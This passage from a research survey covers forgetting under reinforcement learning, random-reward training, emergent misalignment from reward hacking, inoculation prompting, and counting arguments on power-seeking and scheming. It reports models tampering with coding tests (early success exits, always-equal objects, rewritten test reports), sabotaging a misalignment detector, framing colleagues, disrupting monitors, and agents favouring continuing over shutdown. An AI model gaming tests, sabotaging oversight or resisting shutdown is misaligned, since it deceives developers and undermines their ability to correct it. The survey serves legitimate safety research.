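The source of the answers accounted for the difference. Both methods that used the current model's answers also changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same gain in accuracy.

### The projection argument and its idealized update

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the preference for nearby policies with an idealized version of policy gradient, which repeats two steps:

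1. Keep only the correct answers from the current policy and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Of all distributions that are always correct, the result q has the smallest KL(q, current policy).
2. Replace the policy with the one in the available family that has the smallest KL(q, policy).

In the problem with three answers and starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, step 1 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), which is the policy the natural gradient approaches. A softmax table can get as close to this distribution as we like, so the procedure essentially finishes in one round.

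Real policy gradient only begins step 2, taking one small step toward q before it samples new answers. The theorem allows step 2 to be left incomplete, but only if the shortfalls from the best fit add up to a finite total. The plain gradient on a softmax table doesn't meet this condition. Each round's shortfall is at least roughly the probability of the wrong answer, which eventually declines in proportion to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the policy ends up always giving answer 2 instead. Under the natural gradient, the probability of the wrong answer shrinks exponentially, so the total is finite.

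A proof that policy gradient reaches the highest reward need not determine how the policy chooses among equally good actions. For example, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) handles several optimal actions by tracking the sum of their probabilities, without determining how the policy divides that sum among them.

The theorem also needs a family of policies with a special geometric structure, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. Two of its assumptions contradict each other if taken literally, because every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, yet at least one must never give a wrong answer. The theorem therefore makes sense only if the policy approaches perfect accuracy without reaching it.

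The theorem concerns KL(tuned, start), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(start, tuned). The difference matters little for a single question because, if we fix the total probability of wrong answers, both divergences are smallest when the correct answers keep their starting proportions. But a network that can't adjust its answer to each question separately may have to increase one divergence to reduce the other.

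ParityMNIST is a fairly easy test of the theorem because the starting network learned from evenly distributed labels. If all five even digits start out equally likely, the plain gradient also keeps them equal. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) derives the same symmetry for a linear softmax classifier and finds that training on a finite sample of prompts causes deviations from it. A harder test would start from a network that already favors, say, 2 over 8, and check whether fine-tuning preserves or magnifies the ratio of their probabilities.

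### Does closeness predict forgetting elsewhere?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the tasks they hadn't trained on, along with mathematics and safety. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on that task by 11 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised general knowledge accuracy by 15 points with no loss on the other tasks.

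Chen and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the starting model in their main experiments. Removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but also forgot little. These results support the view that forgetting stays low mainly because the training answers are on-policy.

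But KL divergence predicted forgetting less well than in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the table, "own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model generated before training, and "larger model" means supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

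| Starting model and new task | Training | KL(start, tuned) | Average loss on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | own answers | 797 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | larger model | 1,255 | 24.2 |
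| Llama 1B, arithmetic | GRPO | 71 | −0.6 |

GRPO always moved the model least and caused the least forgetting. But between the two supervised methods, the one that moved the model farther caused slightly less forgetting in both examples. Distance is an even less reliable guide to forgetting across tasks. The Llama model moved more than 20 times as far when trained with GRPO on arithmetic as the Qwen model did when trained on its own answers on general knowledge, yet only the Qwen model forgot anything.

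The results for "own answers" also complicate the lesson of the oracle labels. Filtering the starting model's answers for correctness is the first step of the projection argument, so these examples come from the closest optimal distribution. Training on them still caused severe forgetting, probably because the models didn't learn that distribution. They saw at most five answers per question, each twice, whereas a ParityMNIST network has only ten labels to choose from. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting became mild or disappeared, and accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to accuracy after training on the larger model's answers.

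They also built a simulation in which reinforcement learning does not always forget less than supervised fine-tuning. The ideal policy is a pair of bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy in training is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old knowledge behind to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning loses slightly more overlap with the old curve than supervised fine-tuning does (0.70 versus 0.64). If the policy has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one and leave the other nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning loses 0.12 in overlap with the old curve. When the new task is very far from the starting policy, reinforcement learning forgets even with two curves.

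Other work from 2026 is divided. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B farthest from its starting model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close. The paper also used KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting, so it is only partly an independent test of the link between KL divergence and forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of reasoning models kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

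*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the clearest counterexample, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier ability than one trained with supervised fine-tuning, despite having a larger KL divergence. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning can change a model's outputs while preserving much of the internal computation behind its old skills. If so, closeness on the new task is an effect of limited internal change, and not always a reliable sign of it. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves say that the mechanism linking closeness to retention remains unknown.

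### Rewards from a coin toss

On ParityMNIST, the reward rules out half the labels and is the same for the rest. If the reward instead depends only on a coin toss, every answer to every question has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal.

The starting model is one of these optimal policies, so it is the optimal policy closest to itself. The exact policy gradient is also zero, because no answer has an above-average expected reward. From both the projection argument and the exact gradient, we would predict that the model won't change.

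Practical training uses small samples, so even a random reward changes the model. Suppose GRPO samples four answers, a fair coin flip decides whether each is rewarded, and the first and third are. GRPO then makes those two more likely and the other two less likely, whether or not they are correct. The rewards produce no update only when all four flips match, which happens one time in eight.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train OLMo-2, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters, on synthetic arithmetic problems. They started from different checkpoints of its original training. Eight runs from a checkpoint at the end of pretraining improved accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. The next checkpoint had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Eight runs from that checkpoint improved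 accuracy by 26.8 points on average, and four of them went from around 13.5 percent to between 59 and 77.5 percent.

The effect was unstable. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Random rewards could also undo what a model had learned. In one run, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for the first 50 steps and then assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy reached 90.5 percent but had fallen to 3 percent by the end of the run. Under coin tosses, a good policy earns no more on average than a bad one, so the reward did not favor keeping the good policy.

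### The same answers and coin tosses, but different starting models

The two checkpoints generate different answers, so they learn from different material when each trains on its own answers. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint generate four answers to each of 500 questions. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with one question per update.

They repeated this 16 times with new answers and new coin tosses, for 64 runs in total. Within each repetition, both models received the same rewards and, for a given set of answers, the same text. Training changed only a small set of added weights, which started from the same values. The researchers tested the models on 200 other questions.

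| Source of the answers | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Range after | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.5–9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 1.5–80% | 3 of 16 |
| later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0–14% | 2 of 16 |
| later checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 10.5–57% | 6 of 16 |

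In one repetition with the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, while the earlier one rose from 2.5 to 4.5 percent. In another, the later checkpoint fell to 2 percent and the earlier one rose to 8 percent. Both models had the same answers and rewards, so the starting models must have caused the difference.

It is less certain that the later checkpoint learns better on average. Only one of the six tests Mao and colleagues planned remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, which used the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. The tests for larger gains did not reach significance.

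The scores also depend on how the researchers extracted the answers. Some models answered a question correctly and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the second. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the order of the two checkpoints before training reversed, with the earlier one scoring 41.5 percent and the later one 14.5. Under this scoring, training on either set of answers lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to between 21 and 29 percent and raised the later one's to between 38 and 39. The checkpoints still responded differently to training, but the first scoring method had hidden the earlier one's decline.

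Another limitation of the experiment is that the models learned from answers fixed in advance, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they would learn from their own current behavior. The results show that the starting model affects what a given set of updates does, but not which of the model's internal properties are responsible.

A model's accuracy before reward training isn't enough to predict how much it will improve. Two checkpoints from earlier in OLMo-2's pretraining each solved 3.5 percent of the arithmetic problems. After Mao and colleagues trained them with a reward for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. The same checkpoint did better in all four pairs of runs, but four pairs are too few for a statistically significant result.

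Random rewards can lead to a wide range of outcomes even when the starting model is known exactly. The later checkpoint, trained on the earlier one's answers, ended anywhere from 1.5 to 80 percent, depending on which answers the earlier checkpoint generated and which of them were rewarded by coin flip.

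## Language models that learn the same rewarded behavior and differ elsewhere

In the coin-toss experiments, different starting models learned different things from the same answers and rewards. Training instructions also matter. Two models can learn the same trick for earning reward and then behave very differently in unrelated situations, because only one of them was told in its training prompt that the trick was allowed.

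### Cheating on coding tests

A model rewarded for passing coding tests may learn to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, tampered with its tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests.

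The models could hack the tests by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or changing the test report to "passed". They learned about these hacks either from the prompt or from earlier training on invented documents, such as blog posts, that described them.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a news report on the study, one model was asked to help write code for detecting misaligned models and tried to sabotage the research by producing a weakened tool.

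Anthropic then tried to correct the behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this training used chat-like prompts and eliminated the misbehavior in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The correction only partly carried over to situations unlike those in the training.

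### A replication with open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its experiment exactly, because the models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a version with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems with the same three hacks available.

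In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most runs, because the main reward depended only on passing the tests. In the other setting, the models knew about the hacks only from invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to hack there, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Most of the change in unrelated behavior appeared in two tests, Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, each named after the misbehavior it measures. The table shows the share of misaligned responses for some of the models that learned to hack.

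| Model | Source of knowledge about the hacks | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, first seed | documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | documents | 15% | 15% |

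When the prompt described the hacks, Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS 20B earned their reward in the same way but misbehaved in nearly opposite situations. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in either test. On two sets of general questions, misbehavior rates for the models in the table stayed below 8 percent.

Some of this misbehavior had causes other than hacking. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models with the hacks disabled, and the comparison version of Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned. Among the models that learned about the hacks from documents, Olmo 7B was more misaligned on average across the tests, but Olmo 32B showed a clearer increase over its comparison model.

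The researchers conclude that the models learned to hack consistently but became misaligned inconsistently. A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found a clearer effect. It averaged four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition and found that reward hacking increased misalignment whether the models learned about the hacks from prompts or documents.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

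*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behavior. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they fine-tuned it on the same answers but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the resulting model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

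They then tested three sets of examples that make a model broadly misaligned: insecure code, reward hacks, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The last set contains nothing harmful, but models trained on it still gave more misaligned answers elsewhere. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. When tested without that prompt, the models still wrote insecure code, hacked or expressed odd tastes, so they had learned the narrow behavior without most of the broader misalignment.

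Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, wanted to stop the hacking itself from carrying over. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on programs that returned the one answer the visible test expected. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before, perhaps because the examples also taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

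Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, but Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Shallow Beliefs* also found a reduction. Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

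### What a permissive prompt leaves open

For a language model, the prompt is part of the state. Suppose a model can't solve its training problems honestly, so it earns reward only by hacking. The table compares three policies it might learn.

| Policy | Reward if the prompt forbids hacking | Reward if the prompt permits hacking | Behavior outside coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks every test and sabotages other work | full | full | harmful |
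| Hacks every test but does other work honestly | full | full | honest |
| Hacks only with permission and does other work honestly | none | full | honest |

The first and second policies earn the same reward under either prompt. The third policy is also optimal under a permissive prompt, but it earns no reward under a prompt that forbids hacking. A model that already follows instructions is close to the third policy, so it has to change less to reach an optimal policy under the permissive prompt.

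We therefore can't predict from the rewarded behavior alone how a model will act in other contexts. But unlike two maze agents that differ only in their random seed, the inoculated and ordinary models trained on different prompts, and researchers predicted before training which group would behave better. Chance still matters within each group, as the two Olmo 7B runs in the replication show.

### Which explanation the updates strengthen

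A model might write the same rewarded test-hacking code because it is following an instruction, because it is trying to pass by any means, or because it is acting as a malicious character. The proposed mechanism is that training strengthens whichever explanation fits both the code and the prompt. A dishonest character explains the code well if the prompt forbids hacking, but obedience is enough to explain it if the prompt permits hacking.

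MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn an association between reward hacking and misalignment from pretraining text, and that inoculation interrupts this association. Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because a prompt that already elicits the unwanted trait makes the training examples less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere.

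Wichers and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

change without the prompt = k × (rewarded level − level the prompt elicits before training)

The level measures how strongly the model shows the trait, and k is the fraction of the training effect that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose the starting model hacks in 80 percent of its answers when the prompt asks it to and never otherwise, and training raises the rate with the prompt to 100 percent. With k = 1, training adds 20 points both with and without the prompt. If the prompt had no effect on the starting model, training would add 100 points in both cases.

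The formula also explains how a model can keep a narrow habit and lose a broad one. An instruction to be evil already makes the starting model act maliciously, so training adds little malice. If the instruction doesn't also make the model write insecure code, the model still has to learn that in training.

Developers can compare inoculation prompts before training by measuring how much of the unwanted behavior each one elicits from the starting model. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that elicited more of it generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the starting model did not follow any of the prompts, so the comparison failed. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes much more than "Respond as if the above solution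 is correct".

Inoculation can also keep a model from learning something it was meant to learn. When the researchers trained a model to be empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness during training stopped it from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

### Is it only a different prompt?

A simpler explanation is that a model trained with any fixed prompt may learn to behave in the new way only when that prompt is present. This would make k smaller in the formula. With k = 0.6, only 60 of the 100 points would carry over even if the prompt elicited nothing, which would look like partial inoculation.

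In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke examined this possibility by repeating seven of the earlier experimental setups. They attribute part of the effect to it, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, though they used only one random seed for each data point.

A link between what the models learned and the training prompt can't easily explain all of the prompt's effect on misalignment. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt worded much like a successful one but without the mention of subtle errors in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment. Unrelated instructions also worked much worse in the coding experiments by Wichers and colleagues. If the models had tied everything they learned to the training prompt, they should have stopped writing insecure code without it, but they didn't.

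In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well, so learned associations are not completely reliable.

Associations a model already has may be especially hard to replace. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether training on invented documents could change one of these associations and so inoculate models against misalignment from reward hacking. The models appeared to accept the new belief in behavioral tests, but reward hacking still made them misaligned. Documents that created a new association did affect what the models learned from reinforcement learning.

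### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

Inoculation may leave the misbehavior in place under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The copies gave misaligned answers again when the researchers told them to be truth-seeking or honest. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code.

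In a second experiment, models were trained on answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for their name in the format used in training, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. Most models inoculated with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never made the claim without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Among copies that differed only in their random seed, "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some but brought the persona back as much as 90 percent of the time in others.

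Developers could therefore predict that the exact training prompt would bring the behavior back, but not which other prompts would. The same problem occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

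These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, usually on answers the model had not written itself. Training on the model's own answers, which more closely resembles Anthropic's reinforcement learning, had milder side effects in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. After GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers written by another model, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time. When it trained on its own false answers instead, the rate was 11.6 percent, and two similar prompts no longer had any effect.

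Reasoning may also help. With the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1 percent of the time after training on answers that included reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from those answers before training, the rate was 6.3 percent, so the reasoning text itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

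Anthropic's own results support the same conclusion. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts in existing episodes to allow hacking, then used the episodes for supervised fine-tuning. The model still became misaligned, especially when acting as an agent.

### Weaker results in reinforcement learning

Inoculation prompting has worked less well in other reinforcement learning experiments than in Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six prompt variants, ranging from requests to hack to instructions not to. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest when asked to. But models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehavior on the Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption evaluations, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence against inoculation prompting, because each variant had only one run. The training also penalized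 moving away from the starting model, which the researchers suspect reduces misalignment.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured whether inoculation stops the hacking itself from carrying over. A model trained on coding tasks without inoculation hacked 49.8 percent of the time under its training prompt. Inoculated models hacked between 23 and 45 percent of the time under four test prompts, with wide margins of error. These rates might be acceptable to a developer who wants only to prevent broader misalignment, but not to one who also wants code without hacks.

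Finding a suitable prompt can also be difficult. In the case described in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, the only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the training data. A developer who doesn't know exactly what is wrong with the data couldn't have written it.

The starting model matters in some comparisons but not in others. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had pretraining designed to improve their alignment. A strong inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from around 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in all three. However, these models differed much less from one another than Claude and Olmo do.

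Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of being a particular character. In either case, learning to hack would change their other behavior less, so inoculation would have less to prevent. They propose testing both ideas by adding documents about AI safety to a model's earlier training, or by training its character before reinforcement learning.

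## Predicting a new choice by counting the goals that fit training

Researchers had to test the inoculated models to find out how they behaved outside training. In principle, one could instead list every goal that would have produced the same behavior in training and check what most of those goals favor in a new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this idea to an agent that can either shut down or continue, a choice it never faced in training. They argue that the agent will probably continue, because most of the goals that fit its training favor continuing.

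### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar represent a goal as a reward function that gives each state a number. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behavior is optimal in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, for example, the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

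Here we count the rewards that would make a fixed behavior optimal, whereas in the six-state problem we counted the policies that were optimal under a fixed reward.

Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while continuing gives the agent a choice of three. Each outcome gives its reward once, without discounting. Training doesn't constrain any of these four rewards, so we draw them independently from one continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the largest. Shutting down is optimal only if its reward is the largest, so continuing is optimal with probability 3/4.

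We can get the same answer by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, and six of them give the 4 to shutdown. In each of those six, swapping the 4 with any of the other three rewards makes continuing optimal. The swaps produce 6 × 3 = 18 different assignments, which are all the remaining ones.

### The argument step by step

Krakovna and Kramar's proof uses the same kind of swap. In their setting, no reward is negative, and shutting down leads to a terminal state that pays only once. By continuing, the agent can reach *recurrent states*, to which it can keep returning. The proof goes as follows:

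1. Take a training-compatible reward function under which shutting down is optimal.
2. Pick a recurrent state that the agent can reach, and add up its expected visits there, discounting later ones. If the total is above 1, shutting down can be optimal only if the terminal state has a higher reward than the recurrent state.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now earn more by continuing.
4. Neither state came up in training, so the new reward function still fits.
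5. Do the same for each of the n recurrent states that meet the condition in step 2. Every swap gives a different reward function, so at least n of them favor continuing for each one that favors shutdown.

At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favor continuing, which is 3/4 for n = 3. The number n grows with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a recurrent state where the agent can stay counts toward n if it is at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it counts only if it is one step away.

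To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't return to any training state from the new one. They present these assumptions as simplifications and would like later work to relax them.

Step 4 also requires that the swap leave the agent's training behavior optimal. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in training, worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9, but could have walked to the new state in two steps. A single reward of 5 for shutting down would not have made the walk worthwhile. If a swap moves the 5 to a recurrent state, the agent could collect it at every step, for a total of around 40 after discounting for the walk. Its training behavior would no longer be optimal, so the swapped reward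 function would not belong to the set. This problem does not arise if no action in training leads to the new state, as with a game level that the designer adds later.

### The theorems behind the argument

The swaps come from earlier work on power-seeking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a state's *power* as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can choose one of three places to stay has a power of 3/4.

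"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action that keeps more options open than another is optimal for at least half of the permutations of any reward function, excluding permutations where the two tie. A permutation reassigns the same rewards to different states. For agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited time, most permutations therefore favor avoiding shutdown if the agent could settle in several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favor staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

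Turner and colleagues point out that their theorems count all permutations equally, even though people may be more likely to specify some than others. Designers usually try to write a good reward function.

The theorems are also limited to optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that permuting its parameters can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, an apple or a cherry, and these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximizes utility avoids the ghost in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that minimizes utility. An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable.

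Whether a learning algorithm is retargetable depends on what it can learn. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not have trained it to go to another. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and so more likely to train agents that seek power.

Krakovna and Kramar apply this extended theorem to the goals that fit training. They assume that the agent acquires some goal consistent with its training, rather than that the agent is optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that their result is analytic, not experimental.

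### What counts as one outcome?

The prediction depends on whether we count actions or their later consequences. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli explain that a decision procedure retargetable over actions will tend to pick one of the other four, which kills the agent. A procedure retargetable over later consequences will tend to choose the ladder, because the agent can reach most situations only if it stays alive.

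The same problem affects the shutdown example. If we count policies instead of goals, and the new state offers only "shut down" and "continue", exactly half of the deterministic policies that fit training would shut down. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| What we assume | Chance that continuing is optimal |
|---|---|
| Four outcomes with independent rewards, each paid once | 75% |
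| The same, but one way of continuing becomes ten separate outcomes | 92% |
| The same as the first row, but shutdown becomes six separate outcomes | 33% |
| Rewards uniform from 0 to 1; shutdown pays once, the others at every step | 99.98% |
| Rewards uniform from −1 to 0; shutdown pays once, the others at every step | 14% |
| Training makes shutdown best for nine goals in ten; the rest are as in the first row | 7.5% |

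In the second and third rows, the agent can choose among the added outcomes, and each has its own independent reward. Six outcomes for shutdown might differ only in the last line of a log file. If hardly any goal depends on that line, the six rewards should be nearly equal, and counting them separately should barely change the result. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on our assumptions about which differences matter to the agent.

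The fourth and fifth rows use γ = 0.9 and follow Krakovna and Kramar's convention that shutdown gives a reward only once. With positive rewards, this makes 3/4 a very cautious lower bound. With negative rewards, the agent has a reason to stop early, just as the racetrack planner had a reason to finish quickly. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative.

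Even if we accept the count, it leaves much of the agent's behavior open. In the first row, it favors continuing but doesn't predict which of the three outcomes the agent will then choose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves more generally that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks every pair of options. The paper still argues that power is useful for many goals, and that this idea is likely to be most predictive when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

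### Training does not draw goals at random

Turner has since argued against applying these theorems to trained networks. One reason he gives is that, in policy gradient methods, the reward controls how training updates the network. This does not mean that the network will represent that reward, or any other, and try to maximize it in new situations.

He also thinks a random draw from the compatible set predicts poorly. In one of the mazes by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always somewhere near the top-right corner during training. The compatible set includes reward functions that give reward only for reaching the bottom-left corner of a new maze, and a vast number of others unrelated to cheese. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly from this set would hardly ever go to the top right to look for cheese. Yet before he saw any results, Turner predicted that the trained agent would do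 roughly that, by asking which behavior the rewards had reinforced.

Krakovna agreed that the set can't predict behavior in general, but replied that it can still predict power-seeking because so many different goals favor it. She added that the agent doesn't have to represent a reward function explicitly, as long as it has some implicit representation of what it favors.

This reply would work if whatever made the corner attractive had nothing to do with shutdown. The distribution needn't be uniform to give 3/4, but it must treat the four outcomes alike, and inductive bias could easily break this symmetry. An agent trained to stop whenever its operator asks might treat shutdown as one more request to stop, while an agent trained to finish every task might treat it as an obstacle. These agents learned different behavior, so their compatible sets may differ. But if the shutdown choice shares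 no states with their training, the count gives the same answer for both.

### An argument that predicts too much

Krakovna and Kramar's argument is a counting argument. As *counting arguments in ai safety* describes this type of argument, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope criticize the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. There are therefore, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers, so according to the argument, training will probably produce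 a schemer.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network trained to add numbers of up to four digits. Its training set contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each remaining problem has 19,999 possible answers, so nearly every function that fits the training set gets almost all the remaining problems wrong. By this count, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained this way generalize.

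Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them does not explain this. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to fit their training data but fail on other data. The classifiers reached nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53 percent on the test, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, although many of the bad solutions were close to the one it found.

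These results are strong evidence against a uniform draw, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do the first time it could shut down, because the addition problems in the test were of the same kind as those in training. The CoinRun agents also generalized in an orderly way, but toward the wrong goal.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantive weight, since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward. They answered that an equally hazy argument would have led people to expect overfitting. One reader objected that engineers had worked for years on methods that prevent overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. Nobody has yet done comparable work to prevent scheming.

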